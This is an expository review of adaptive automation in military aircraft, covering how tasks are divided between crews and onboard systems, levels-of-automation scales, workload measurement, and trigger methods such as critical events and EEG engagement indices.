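# Adaptive automation and the division of tasks between military aircrews and onboard intelligent systems

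## Tasks, crews and automation: the background

Military aircraft carry software that can do part of the crew's work, from holding an altitude to sorting threats on a display. Function allocation is the decision about which tasks a person does and which a machine does. Designers have mostly made that decision once, on the ground, and it has stayed fixed in flight. Adaptive automation changes its share of the work during flight, in response to the crew, the aircraft or the situation. *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, traces the idea to the engineer William Rouse in 1976. Automation itself is far older, and many long-range aircraft had gyroscopic autopilots by the start of the Second World War. By the 1960s some airliners could land themselves.

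### The crew's work and how two people divide it

A crew's first job is to fly the aircraft, which means holding heading, altitude and airspeed and keeping clear of the ground. The crew must also navigate, talk to controllers and other aircraft, monitor fuel, engines and sensors, and in combat find targets, use weapons and avoid the enemy's weapons. These tasks compete for the same eyes, hands and attention. *Low-Level and Tactical Formation*, a US Navy flight text, teaches students to climb away from the ground before they diagnose any malfunction, because a pilot at 500 feet who gets absorbed in a fault can fly into the ground.

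Two pilots usually divide the work between a pilot flying and a pilot monitoring. *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), guidance from the FAA, the US civil aviation regulator, defines the pilot flying as whoever controls the aircraft's path at a given moment. The pilot monitoring watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations from the intended path and steps in if necessary. That second role used to be called "pilot not flying", but in 2003 the FAA favoured the present name, reasoning that it makes more sense to describe pilots by what they are doing.

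Army helicopter crews work the same way. In 2026 the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported on the January 2025 collision of an Army Black Hawk and an airliner near Washington. About sixteen minutes before the collision, the instructor pilot gave the controls to the other pilot, and from then on monitored the flight and handled the radio. A crew chief sat behind them. Crew chiefs monitor instruments and fuel and watch for traffic and obstacles.

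The F-15E, a two-seat American strike fighter, has a pilot in front and a weapon systems officer behind, who mainly operates the sensors and weapons but also has a control stick. Under the U.S. Air Force's operating manual for the type, *AFMAN11-2F-15EV3* (2020), the weapon systems officer may fly the aircraft, but not during takeoff, landing, air refuelling, close formation, tactical manoeuvring or weapons delivery, and not below 1,000 feet (there are narrow exceptions for training and practice approaches). The crew can rearrange many of its other duties in the preflight briefing, but it cannot change these restrictions. Some duties depend on who is flying at the time. For example, whoever is not flying calls out when the aircraft is 1,000 feet above its level-off altitude. A two-person crew therefore already reassigns tasks in flight, within limits set by the Air Force.

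The manual also sets a strict procedure for handing over the controls. One crew member says "you have the aircraft", and the other answers "I have the aircraft" and lightly shakes the stick. If the intercom fails, a crew member shakes the stick to take control or pushes the rudder pedals back and forth to pass it. The procedure ensures that both people always know who is flying. Software that takes over a task or gives one back needs an equivalent procedure.

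### Static, adaptable and adaptive automation

*Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a review from the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, sorts automation by how the division of work can change in flight. Altitude hold, which keeps a helicopter at a chosen height while the pilot attends to something else, can illustrate all of the review's categories.

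In static automation, the design fixes the machine's share of the work. An autopilot set to hold 300 feet, for example, does so in the same way whether the pilot is idle or overloaded. The crew can switch the mode on or off, but the system does not adjust itself.

In adaptable automation, the crew changes how much of the work the machine does during flight. Suppose the same autopilot can control height alone, height and heading, or the whole route. The pilot might give it only the height on a quiet leg, then hand over the whole route when the radio gets busy. Vogl and colleagues see a drawback in leaving this choice to the pilot, because it adds a task for someone who may already have too many.

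In adaptive automation, the system adjusts how much of the work it does. The settings are the same as before, but the software chooses between them by monitoring, for example, the pilot's heart rate or the phase of flight. It switches to a more automated setting when the pilot appears overloaded. When demand drops, it returns control of altitude so that the pilot has something to do.

Static and adaptable automation are harder to separate than their definitions suggest, since switching on a mode already changes who does what. The older literature also uses these terms more loosely. In *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, a NASA memorandum, Prinzel (2003) describes adaptive automation as pilot and system sharing control over the changes, so a change that the pilot starts can also count as adaptive. Two experiments on "adaptive automation" may therefore have tested quite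 different things.

A description of any such system has to answer these questions separately:

- Which task moves? It might be the height, the radio or the defence against missiles. Paul Fitts's list of 1951, which set out what people and machines each do better, was an early attempt at an answer. Some tasks cannot move at all. An aerodynamically unstable aircraft needs corrections faster than any pilot can make them, so the computer has to keep that job.
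- What is the trigger, meaning the event or measurement that causes the task to move? Candidates include an event in the mission, a measurement of the pilot, and a prediction from a model of the pilot.
- Who has invocation authority, the right to start the change? The crew may hold it, or the machine, or both. Rouse, whom Prinzel quotes, expected that the machine would often have to start the change, because the person who needs help is by then too busy to ask for it.

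Different triggers can be combined with different rules for pilot consent. One altitude hold might respond to a pilot's rising heart rate and request permission before taking control of altitude. Another might respond to a missile launch and take control immediately. Both are adaptive, but a pilot would probably feel very differently about them.

### Workload, situation awareness and being out of the loop

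Workload is the demand a task places on a person relative to that person's capacity, which varies from person to person. As Parasuraman and colleagues point out, a superior pilot has attention to spare in conditions that use all of an average pilot's attention, so automation designed for the average pilot wastes some of the superior pilot's skill.

The Black Hawk flight is an example of high crew workload. In the 47 seconds before the controller first told the crew about the airliner, the instructor pilot made a position report, told the other pilot to add right pedal, advised a turn, corrected the altitude and pointed out a crane, while the pilot flying coped with a gusty tailwind. Investigators later asked another Army pilot, with more than 600 hours in the type, to retrace the route in a simulator set to similar weather. That pilot reported having too little spare capacity to attend easily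 to anything else.

Researchers often measure workload by asking people about it. The standard questionnaire is NASA-TLX, the Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the pilot rates six aspects of it from 0 to 100. The pilot then goes through all 15 possible pairs of those aspects and picks, in each pair, the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times an aspect wins is its weight, so the weights add up to 15. Here is an invented set of answers after a low-level flight:

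| Aspect | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 90 | 4 | 360 |
| Performance (0 = perfect, 100 = failure) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |

The products sum to 1,100, and dividing by 15 gives an overall workload of about 73. Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings, which here gives 60, so comparing scores between studies requires knowing which version each one used.

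NASA-TLX is of limited use for adaptive automation because the pilot fills it in afterwards. It can show whether a system lowered workload over a flight or a phase of one, but it can't be used to trigger the software to take over in the moment. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore want a measure that works from second to second or minute to minute. The candidates are the pilot's performance, on the main task or on a small extra one, and bodily signals such as heart rate and brain activity.

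Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Mica Endsley, the psychologist whose model Vogl and colleagues use, calls these parts perception, comprehension and projection. A pilot can see something and still misunderstand it or fail to predict what it will do. When the controller told the Black Hawk crew about an airliner near a bridge to the south, several aircraft were approaching from that direction, each a point of light in the dark. The instructor pilot replied almost at once that the traffic was in sight, but the NTSB concluded that the instructor had probably picked out the wrong light.

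As a result, the crew wrongly predicted the airliner's path. Most aircraft landing towards the north used the main runway, which would have kept them to the helicopter's right. This airliner was circling to a different runway, used by only 5 to 7 per cent of such arrivals in the previous year, and radio interference had removed the word "circling" from the controller's message. Seconds before the collision, the instructor asked the other pilot to come left, which would have made sense if the airliner had been where the instructor seems to have believed it was. The crew, busy and working with partial information, lost track of the situation even though automation had not taken over any of their tasks.

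Out-of-the-loop performance loss occurs when a person who has been watching automation do a task detects failures and takes over control more slowly or less well. Parasuraman and colleagues quote McDaniel's 1988 estimate that a fighter pilot who watches the automation continuously can step in about one second after a failure, while one busy with something else needs several seconds, because they must first notice the failure and then work out what has failed and what to do.

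Those seconds matter near the ground. If the autopilot of a jet flying at 500 feet and 480 knots fails and lets the nose drop five degrees below level, the jet sinks at about 70 feet per second and will hit the ground in roughly seven seconds. Reacting after four seconds instead of one cuts the time left for recovery from six seconds to three. McDaniel concluded that pilots dare not look away from a critical task that the machine is doing. If so, automating the task frees their hands but very little of their attention.

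Altitude hold, the favourable example given earlier, has the same problem. In a helicopter simulation by Bortolussi and Vidulich, described by Parasuraman and colleagues, it improved performance and pilots reported low workload, but they were significantly slower to respond to unexpected events in the hover. If only workload had been measured, altitude hold would have looked like a success. Later experiments have tested how general the loss is and whether giving the task back to the pilot for limited periods, known as return of control, reduces it.

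### The hope and the worry

Adaptive automation is meant to keep workload from getting too low or too high. The machine takes over tasks when the pilot is overloaded and gives some back when the pilot has too little to do, so that the pilot stays involved and in practice. Overload matters more than underload for fighter crews. Parasuraman and colleagues thought boredom was a smaller problem in military flying than in airliners, except in long-haul transports.

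There is a reasonable argument for letting onboard systems act without being asked, because pilots are least likely to look for help when they are busiest. The Black Hawk crew had tablets with an application that could have alerted them to the airliner 48 seconds before the collision. Army pilots told the NTSB that they did not usually monitor the tablets on these low-level routes because the flying was too demanding, and that their helmets could not receive the tablet's audio.

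The worry is that adaptive automation may transfer tasks at a bad moment. If high workload triggers the transfer, the machine will take over tasks just when the pilot has the least attention left to notice. A pilot who misses the change may fight the autopilot, or leave a task alone in the belief that the software is still handling it. Handing a task back is risky too, since the pilot may be thinking hardest about what comes next when heart rate suggests a quiet spell.

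Earl Wiener, who studied airline cockpits, coined the term "clumsy automation" for systems that reduce workload when it is already low and increase it when it is high. Prinzel gives the example of a co-pilot who has to reprogram the flight computer for a new descent path when they should be looking out for other aircraft. An adaptive system that required confirmation of every change could easily be clumsy in the same way. In 1994, Charles Billings and David Woods called adaptive automation, as it then stood, a potentially serious threat to the authority a pilot needs to be responsible for the safety of the flight.

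Experimental evidence on adaptive automation has been slow to accumulate. In 1992 Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet reliably demonstrated the approach in a laboratory, a simulator or a cockpit. Three decades later Vogl and colleagues searched four databases for aviation research published from 2014 to 2023 and screened the results down to 133 articles, which they read in full. Most were literature reviews, design specifications or philosophical papers, and only 13 used an adaptive system in an aviation task.

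## Fitts lists and levels of automation

Engineers have usually divided work between people and machines by comparing what each does well. The best-known comparison comes from *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), edited by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University. It was a research plan that ten psychologists wrote for the board developing air traffic control in the United States. The psychologists considered four possible systems, from full automation to human controllers with better displays and computers. To help choose between them, they compared people with the machines of the day.

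| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying large forces smoothly |
| Recognising patterns | Repeating routine tasks |
| Improvising | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many things at once |
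| Exercising judgement | |

Some of these entries rest on measurements. The entry on speed draws on a 1947 experiment in which pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented were suddenly shown their instruments and had to level the aircraft. They took 1.55 seconds on average just to begin moving the controls, and an autopilot would have been much quicker. Others rest on everyday observation. For example, people recognise their own car in any light, from any angle and under any amount of dust, which no instrument could do in 1951.

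Fitts's group called the list a starting point. They warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do, and that some of their statements about people were little better than informed opinion. Their first research objective was a proper study of the relative abilities of people and machines. They wrote that cost, training and maintaining skills also mattered, but did not examine those subjects in detail.

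They were firmer that people are poor monitors of machines, a point that isn't on the list. In long periods of inactivity people get bored and sometimes fall asleep, and a person who has not been following the traffic cannot make intelligent decisions when the equipment fails. The group therefore wanted machines to monitor people, and wanted people to have jobs that kept them active. Even so, they asked for research to test whether people really monitor so badly.

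### Dividing up a missile warning

When a missile is heading for a fighter, the crew or onboard systems have to detect it, recognise it as a missile, work out when it will arrive, choose a response and carry it out. The response might be to release flares, which draw away heat-seeking missiles, to turn hard, or both.

Some of these tasks are easy to allocate with the list. Working out the arrival time is calculation, so the computer should do it. Recognising the missile depends on perceiving patterns, so in 1951 it would have gone to a person. Detection is harder to allocate. The eye is very sensitive, but the missile may be behind the pilot, and Fitts's group conceded that instruments can pick up wavelengths that people cannot.

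The Fitts list does not settle whether the pilot or the machine should choose the response. The pilot is better suited to the judgement involved, but the machine is better suited to choosing very fast while the pilot is doing several other things. The list has no rule for weighing judgement against speed. It also does not account for the pilot's workload, although a pilot on a quiet patrol might manage a decision that the same pilot would miss in a dogfight.

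Several entries are also out of date. The authors wrote that nobody had built a machine that could reason inductively, but machine learning is almost entirely inductive.

Later writers found similar faults. Inagaki's handbook chapter *Adaptive Automation* (2003) reports complaints that the list is too general and not quantitative. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who worked on remotely controlled machines, objected that using the list requires data about the particular situation, which mostly do not exist.

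Inagaki's own objection is that a fixed division of tasks is often the wrong goal. Airline pilots usually control both steering and altitude themselves at takeoff. They may hand altitude to the automation during the climb, often hand over both tasks in the cruise, and may take one back for the descent. A designer who had to assign the two tasks permanently would have only four options, none of them practical. William Rouse, who originated adaptive automation, recalled reaching the idea in much the same way. Frustrated with Fitts-style lists, he asked why a task that either the person or the computer could do acceptably should belong to only one of them.

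### Ten levels of automation

If a task can move between manual and automatic control, designers need names for the positions in between. Most later work starts from a scale in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The table paraphrases a simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992 and applies it to the missile warning.

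| Level | Sheridan's scale | The missile warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer gives no help | The pilot spots the missile, chooses a response and carries it out |
| 2 | It offers every option | The display lists all available responses |
| 3 | It narrows the options to a few | The display shows flares, or flares with a left turn |
| 4 | It suggests one | The display recommends flares |
| 5 | It acts if the person approves | The flares go when the pilot presses a button |
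| 6 | It acts unless the person vetoes in time | The flares go after one second unless the pilot cancels |
| 7 | It acts, and always informs the person | The flares go at once and a voice announces it |
| 8 | It acts, and informs the person on request | The pilot can look up what happened |
| 9 | It acts, and chooses whether to inform the person | The pilot may or may not hear about it |
| 10 | It decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | The pilot has no part in the response |

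For a busy pilot, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most, because it changes what happens if the pilot does nothing. Suppose the warning comes four seconds before the missile arrives, and the flares must be released at least two seconds before it arrives. At level 5, the pilot has two seconds to notice the suggestion, read it and approve it. The pilots in the 1947 experiment needed more than 1.5 seconds to start moving the controls, though their task was harder than pressing a button. At level 6, with one second allowed for a veto, the system releases the flares three seconds before the missile arrives, even if the pilot never looks at the display. However, a false alarm also releases flares unless the pilot catches it within that second.

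The scale combines several things that designers might want to set separately. Levels 2 to 4 cover advice, levels 5 and 6 cover permission, and levels 7 to 9 mostly cover what the pilot finds out afterwards. The scale has no level for software that shows the pilot everything as it happens but accepts no veto.

Parasuraman and colleagues describe two of the ten levels in McDaniel's 1988 scale of automation for combat aircraft. At level 6, consent automation, the system displays its intended action and waits for the pilot to agree. Below this level, the pilot has to designate or define the functions that the machine will perform. At level 9, monitored automation, the system carries out a series of operations by itself, and the pilot can watch but cannot change them.

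The numbers on the two scales do not match. McDaniel's level 6 corresponds to Sheridan's level 5, since both require approval, while Sheridan's level 6 lets the machine go ahead if the pilot stays silent. If two engineers agreed on "level 6" without naming the scale, one could build a system that waits for the pilot's approval and the other a system that proceeds unless the pilot objects.

Parasuraman and colleagues reported that by 1992 most designers of adaptive systems favoured requiring the operator's consent. The American Pilot's Associate programme planned an electronic crew member that would act without consent only if waiting would have immediate, dire consequences. A missile warning would nearly always meet that condition. The British Cognitive Cockpit project later had pilots authorise levels of automation for individual tasks.

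### Four stages instead of one number

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed rating the parts of a function separately. As Inagaki explains, their model has four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the action. Each stage can have its own level of automation.

Airliners show why this helps. If an engine catches fire during takeoff, the warning system may automate acquisition by holding back the fire bell until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet, so that the crew can concentrate on getting airborne. An enhanced ground-proximity system automates analysis by comparing the aircraft's position with a terrain database and colouring the high ground on the display. The collision-avoidance system TCAS also automates the decision, for example by telling the pilots to climb. The pilots should begin the manoeuvre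 within five seconds, but they may disregard the instruction if they are sure it is wrong. The TCAS that Inagaki described in 2003 could not fly the manoeuvre, so Inagaki put it at level 4 for both decision and action.

The missile warning can be placed on the model in the same way. This is one possible design, not a description of a real aircraft:

| Stage | What the system does | Level |
|---|---|---|
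| Acquiring information | Sensors watch in all directions, and software filters out signals that do not resemble a missile | High |
| Analysing it | Software classifies the threat and estimates its arrival time | High |
| Deciding | Software recommends flares and a left turn | 4 |
| Acting: flares | The flares go after one second unless the pilot cancels | 6 |
| Acting: turn | The pilot flies the turn | 1 |

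The first two rows have no numbers because Sheridan's levels are worded in terms of options and vetoes, which do not fit information gathering. The action stage has two rows because the flares and the turn are automated at different levels. A single number for the whole system would leave out most of this detail.

The model also lets an adaptive system make smaller changes. When the pilot is overloaded, the software could release the flares at once, at level 7, without changing how the turn is handled. But the stages depend on one another. Even if a designer leaves every decision to the crew, the software can still determine what they know when they decide. If the filter removes the signal of a real missile, no warning appears, and the pilot's authority over the response is useless.

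Levels of automation for carrying out actions have mostly stayed low in aviation, and Inagaki questions whether they always should. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, began to climb as soon as the ground-proximity alarm sounded, but they forgot to retract the speed brake they had extended earlier to descend. The aircraft hit the ground. Inagaki argues that an automatic mechanism could have retracted the brake when the pilots applied full thrust, since it is hard to imagine anyone wanting full thrust with the brake extended. Such a mechanism would have automated only the action, because the pilots had already decided to climb.

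### The objection to dividing tasks at all

Rating four stages instead of one function still assumes that a designer can hand over pieces of work one at a time. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, attacked that assumption. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Dividing work by comparing abilities assumes that a machine can take over one task and leave the rest of the job as it was.
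2. The rest of the job does not stay as it was. Automation transforms what people do, and they have to adapt their skills and routines to it.
3. A comparison made before the change therefore doesn't describe the people, or the work, after it.
4. Designers should spend less effort on who does what and more on how people and automation can get along together.

Automatic flares illustrate the second step. The pilot no longer has to press the button, but has the new tasks of knowing how many flares the system has used, whether it was responding to a real missile, and whether it is about to release more. A designer who counted only the button press would overlook these tasks and underestimate the pilot's workload.

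Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) write in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that substitution works only if the parts do not interact. In a cockpit, they nearly always interact. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX, which had software meant to make it handle like earlier 737s. Pilots did not know the software existed, and it pushed the nose down in two fatal accidents. The designers had added it without considering what the pilots would need to know about it.

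David Woods had made a related point about airliners in a 1998 report for NASA with Nadine Sarter. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* raised the possibility that cockpit problems people blamed on too much automation or on human error were really breakdowns in coordination between pilots and machines. On that view, reassigning tasks between them will not fix the problem if neither can track what the other is doing.

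The second step of the argument is well supported, but the last one goes too far if it means that designers can stop asking who does what. Someone still has to decide whether the cockpit gets a flare button, though good coordination may change the answer. Sheridan took a middle position, borrowed from an earlier critic named Jordan. He proposed that designers stop treating people and machines as competitors but keep the facts about what each does best, because the two complement each other.

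The critics are also less fair to the 1951 report than to the way engineers used its list. Fitts's group warned that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot could lose skill in manual flying, which is an example of automation changing the person. Hollnagel and Dekker present Fitts as wanting to improve the worker to suit the machine and quote a line to that effect, but the line is from Dupin, a nineteenth-century textbook author. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, quoted it in the foreword and then welcomed a newer principle, that machines should be made for people. The mistake makes the report look cruder than it was, but it does not affect the case against substitution.

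The list has probably lasted because it is short, applies to almost any machine and matches much of what engineers already do, which is to automate routine and fast work first and leave people the parts that are hard to specify. Joe, O'Hara and colleagues (2015) wrote that most allocation methods still begin by comparing human and machine abilities and only then consider cost, regulations and workers' health and safety. The list is therefore a fair description of engineering habits, but it is weaker as advice because a common habit can still produce bad cockpits. Fitts came to a similar view, and in 1962 called the attempt at a list trivial and somewhat misleading.

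### Whether levels mislead designers

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, objected instead to using levels to specify autonomous systems. The board reasoned that every military system involves people somewhere and that its performance depends on how they and the software work together, whereas levels draw attention to the machine's independence. Levels also suggest that a whole vehicle has one fixed degree of autonomy, although the division of work varies by function, by mission phase, and between the operator and the commander. The board therefore recommended that the department drop levels and have designers set out who is responsible for each cognitive function, when that changes, and what they give up by choosing one arrangement over another.

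Part of this objection applies only to crude uses of levels of automation. The 2000 model separates the stages of a function, and an adaptive system changes its levels during the mission. The complaint about teamwork is harder to answer. The missile table shows how much authority the software has at each stage, but not how the pilot learns that the flares are about to be released, or how the software detects that the pilot has begun to turn the other way.

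Mica Endsley defended levels of automation in the 2018 paper *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design*. Designers have to choose how much the machine does, whatever they call that choice, and Endsley argued that it affects the operator's workload and situation awareness. Experiments in which people took over after automation failed, many of them by Endsley and the engineer David Kaber, have measured some of these effects. Kaber, in the same exchange as Endsley's paper, was more willing to criticise the existing scales but wanted better models of how automation affects people. Those models would still need some way to describe how much the machine does.

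Since then, the two sides have moved closer in practice. *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) cites a 2019 review by Roth and colleagues, who concluded that allocation consists mainly of exploring the trade-offs between alternative divisions of work. That is close to what the Defense Science Board wanted. Vogl and colleagues, writing for the US Army the same year, still start from Fitts and the 2000 model, but they want the level of automation to change with the pilot's workload and the system to explain its decisions.

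The European project AI4REALNET, which works on air traffic, railways and electricity grids, combines the approaches more openly. *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role* describes the project's Supportive AI Framework, which Waefler and colleagues published in 2025. The framework treats people and AI as one joint system, as the critics of substitution recommend, and bases that system on their complementary strengths, much as Sheridan did. It also requires people to take an active part instead of watching the AI or receiving its output. Fitts's group had asked for active human roles in 1951, arguing that inactive people stop paying attention.

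## What should trigger a change of task: the US Navy programme and its successors

An adaptive system needs a rule for when to move a task between the crew and the machine. The US Navy began studying that problem around 1989 in a research programme called Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits, run from its aircraft laboratory in Warminster, Pennsylvania. The programme aimed to produce design guidelines for fighter cockpits, not a working system. Much of the evidence came from volunteers at a computer, who worked on versions of NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a test in which people simultaneously hold a drifting cursor on target, watch lights and dials, and manage fuel.

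Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, set out the design options for adaptive automation. Automation can respond to events in the mission or to measurements of the pilot. It can take over a whole task, take over part of one, or change the form of a task that the pilot keeps, for example by accepting a spoken command in place of a manual one. The effect also depends on whether the task is a fixed response, such as pressing the same button whenever a warning light comes on, or requires diagnosis and planning, as managing fuel does. These distinctions give twelve combinations, and Morrison's chart marks those for which little or no data existed.

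In an early experiment in the programme, making a tracking task faster surprisingly improved volunteers' performance on a separate sorting task, while their tracking did not change significantly. Morrison suspected that they had switched to a different way of tracking. If so, a designer cannot predict the effect of automating one task by looking at that task alone.

One of the programme's 13 provisional guidelines was to automate the harder and less rewarding tasks, because pilots drift towards the easier ones anyway. Morrison described this as implicit consent, but a pilot who neglects the threat display because flying is more rewarding has not agreed to hand that task to the automation.

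The programme's choice between events and measurements leaves out a third option, predicting the pilot's state from a model. Parasuraman and colleagues, writing for the same laboratory, included models and split measurement in two, so they compared four methods.

### Events in the mission

Critical-event logic changes the level of automation when the aircraft detects certain events, such as a missile launch or the start of an attack. Before the flight, planners write rules that set which change each event triggers. For example, the start of a "pop-up" attack, in which a low-flying jet climbs sharply to aim at its target, could switch all the aircraft's defences to automatic. If the attack never happens, the pilot keeps control of the defences.

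Michael Barnes and Jeff Grossman, who proposed the method in 1985, described three versions. In emergency logic, the system acts without the pilot, for instance when it detects a surface-to-air missile within a critical range. Executive logic automates the preparation but leaves the final decision to the pilot. Automated display logic automates the less important display tasks so that the pilot can concentrate on the event.

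The Navy already had something similar at sea. The commander of a ship with the Aegis air-defence system could set it to prepare a missile when an enemy aircraft reached a given range, while a person still pressed the fire button. In the most automatic mode, the system would fire by itself.

The method's weakness is that the defences switch to automatic at the start of every pop-up attack, whether the pilot is struggling or has attention to spare. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that rules could interact in unforeseen ways. For example, one rule might turn on a jammer whenever an enemy radar locks on, while another stops all transmissions below 500 feet to keep the jet hidden. Both are sensible, but a lock-on at 300 feet would trigger both, and they conflict. Aegis limited this danger by keeping its set of rules small enough for the planner to understand.

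The method's simplicity is also its main advantage, because a pilot can learn the rules before takeoff and know when to expect a change. Automatic ground collision avoidance, which takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground, works on the same principle.

### Measured workload

With a workload trigger, the software takes over a task when the pilot's performance suggests little spare capacity, and returns it when capacity recovers. For example, it might take over navigation when the pilot becomes slow to answer a simple recurring signal.

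According to Parasuraman and colleagues, measures based on a small extra task like this were the most reliable available, but an extra task is awkward to give a busy pilot. Measuring performance on the main task avoids that problem, but pilots can keep up a very high standard for a while by working harder and neglecting minor duties. Their flying may therefore look fine until shortly before it deteriorates.

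The measure also has to show which kind of capacity has run out. A pilot overloaded by displays may still be able to listen to the radio, so having the system take over the radio will not help much. By 1990, researchers had made less progress on this than on detecting high workload in general.

Pilots also manage their own workload by planning ahead and postponing tasks. A task that software detects as neglected may therefore be one the pilot has sensibly decided to do later. Peter Hancock and Mark Chignell tried to allow for such strategies in a 1988 model, in which workload depends on how far away the goal seems, how much time remains and how much effort the person must make. Its predictions generally fitted the results of an experiment well, but the task was to hit targets of changing size, which is very different from flying a fighter.

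### Signals from the body

Psychophysiological triggers use signals such as heart rate, pupil size and the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. The system first needs a profile of each pilot that links the signals to states such as high workload or low vigilance. In flight, it compares new readings with the profile and passes the result to software that decides whether to move a task. The idea goes back to a programme that DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded in the 1970s.

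The signals are attractive because they continue even when the pilot is not touching anything. Someone supervising automation may think hard for several minutes and press a button only once. Brain signals can also help identify the source of a delay. The P300, a brain response that occurs about a third of a second after an event, reflects perception and thought but not the preparation of a movement. If a pilot reacts slowly and the P300 changes too, the delay probably comes from thinking.

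Physiological readings are hard to interpret. Parasuraman and colleagues pointed out that a reaction time of 200 milliseconds is fast under almost any conditions, whereas a P300 of 15 microvolts cannot be interpreted without knowing how the researcher recorded it. The equipment would also have to pick out a response to a single event in an electrically noisy cockpit. Heart-rate variability is easier to record, but many sources of workload affect it. Pilots may also dislike being monitored.

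### Models of the pilot

The last method predicts the pilot's workload from a list of the tasks in progress and a theory of how people do them. One such theory is Christopher Wickens's multiple-resource theory, in which tasks interfere when they draw on the same mental resource. Watching a moving target and studying a map both use vision and spatial thinking, so a system built on the theory might take over one of them. It would leave the pilot to listen to the radio, because that uses hearing and language.

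Other models treat the pilot as a single server and the events that need attention as a queue of customers. In 1978 Walden and Rouse tested such a model with people who flew a simulated route and handled aircraft subsystems. Flying slowed their handling of the subsystems, but a harder route did not slow it further. If the same is true in a real cockpit, automation would free more attention by taking over the flying than by making it easier. Models can also infer the pilot's intent from control actions, as the later Pilot's Associate did.

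Rouse's criterion, as quoted by Prinzel, was that aid should increase when performance "will unacceptably degrade" without it. Meeting this criterion requires a forecast, and a measurement shows only the present or the recent past. A model can predict the decline, so aid can increase before performance becomes unacceptable.

The forecast's accuracy depends on the theory behind it, though, and the theories conflict. Wickens's theory predicts that two demanding tasks will interfere if they need the same resource, but according to Tim Shallice's theory of attention, a practised person can combine them into one larger skill. A system based on Wickens's theory could therefore take a task from an expert who was managing both well.

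In combat, the enemy will also try to create situations that the model's designers did not foresee. Parasuraman and colleagues thought that combining methods might work better than using any one alone, but regarded critical-event logic as the baseline until the problems of measuring and modelling pilots were solved.

Shallice's theory also suggests that the timing of changes matters. After a long period of automation, a pilot may need time to recover the skill of doing the task alongside everything else, and very frequent changes may prevent that skill from stabilising. A 1996 experiment on return of control examined part of this problem.

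### Switching a task with brain waves

NASA researchers built the loop that the Navy report had only described. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, used EEG to switch a task between manual and automatic control. They needed a numerical measure of a person's engagement to evaluate designs for automated flight decks.

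The best of the seven formulas they tried was:

engagement = beta ÷ (alpha + theta)

Each term is the power of the brain's electrical activity in a band of frequencies: theta from 4 to 8 cycles per second, alpha from 8 to 13 and beta from 13 to 22. Beta tends to rise with arousal, and theta tends to be high when attention is low. If beta is 6 units, alpha 8 and theta 4, the index is 6 ÷ (8 + 4), or 0.5. If beta then rises to 7 and alpha falls to 6, the index rises to 0.7.

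The researchers compared two rules for responding to such a change:

- Under negative feedback, the system counteracts the change. A rising index switches the task to automatic, which should make the person less engaged, and a falling index switches it to manual.
- Under positive feedback, the system reinforces the change. A rising index gives the person manual control, which should raise engagement further, and a falling index leaves the person watching the automation.

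If an index reflects engagement, negative feedback should hold it fairly steady by switching the task often, and positive feedback should let it drift towards an extreme. Pope and colleagues judged the formulas by how clearly they produced this pattern. The test, which had only six participants, shows that the index responds to the change of task, but not that anyone does the task better.

Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, repeated the experiment with 36 students and measured their tracking. The system updated the index every two seconds and switched the tracking task between manual and automatic control according to whether the index was rising or falling, while the other tasks in the battery stayed automatic. Each student did three 16-minute trials, in which four-minute blocks of negative and positive feedback alternated.

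With the beta ÷ (alpha + theta) index, negative feedback again produced more switches. Average tracking error was about 8 per cent lower under negative feedback (11.07) than under positive feedback (12.03). Technical problems limited the tracking data to 18 students.

The result is encouraging but provides little evidence on whether adaptive automation is worth having. Freeman found that one way of switching a task by EEG worked better than another, which the researchers had expected to be unstable. The study had no group with fixed automation or with switches at random times.

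The rule also responds to whether the index is rising or falling, not to its level. If a very engaged person's index slipped from 0.90 to 0.85, the system would give that person the tracking task. If a drowsy person's index rose from 0.30 to 0.35, the system would take the task away. Freeman suggested that later experiments use the level as well.

In *A Bio-Cybernetic System for Adaptive Automation* (1995), Lawrence Prinzel and three colleagues, including Freeman, tested the loop with one task and with several. The system could moderate people's engagement and was sensitive to the added load of more tasks.

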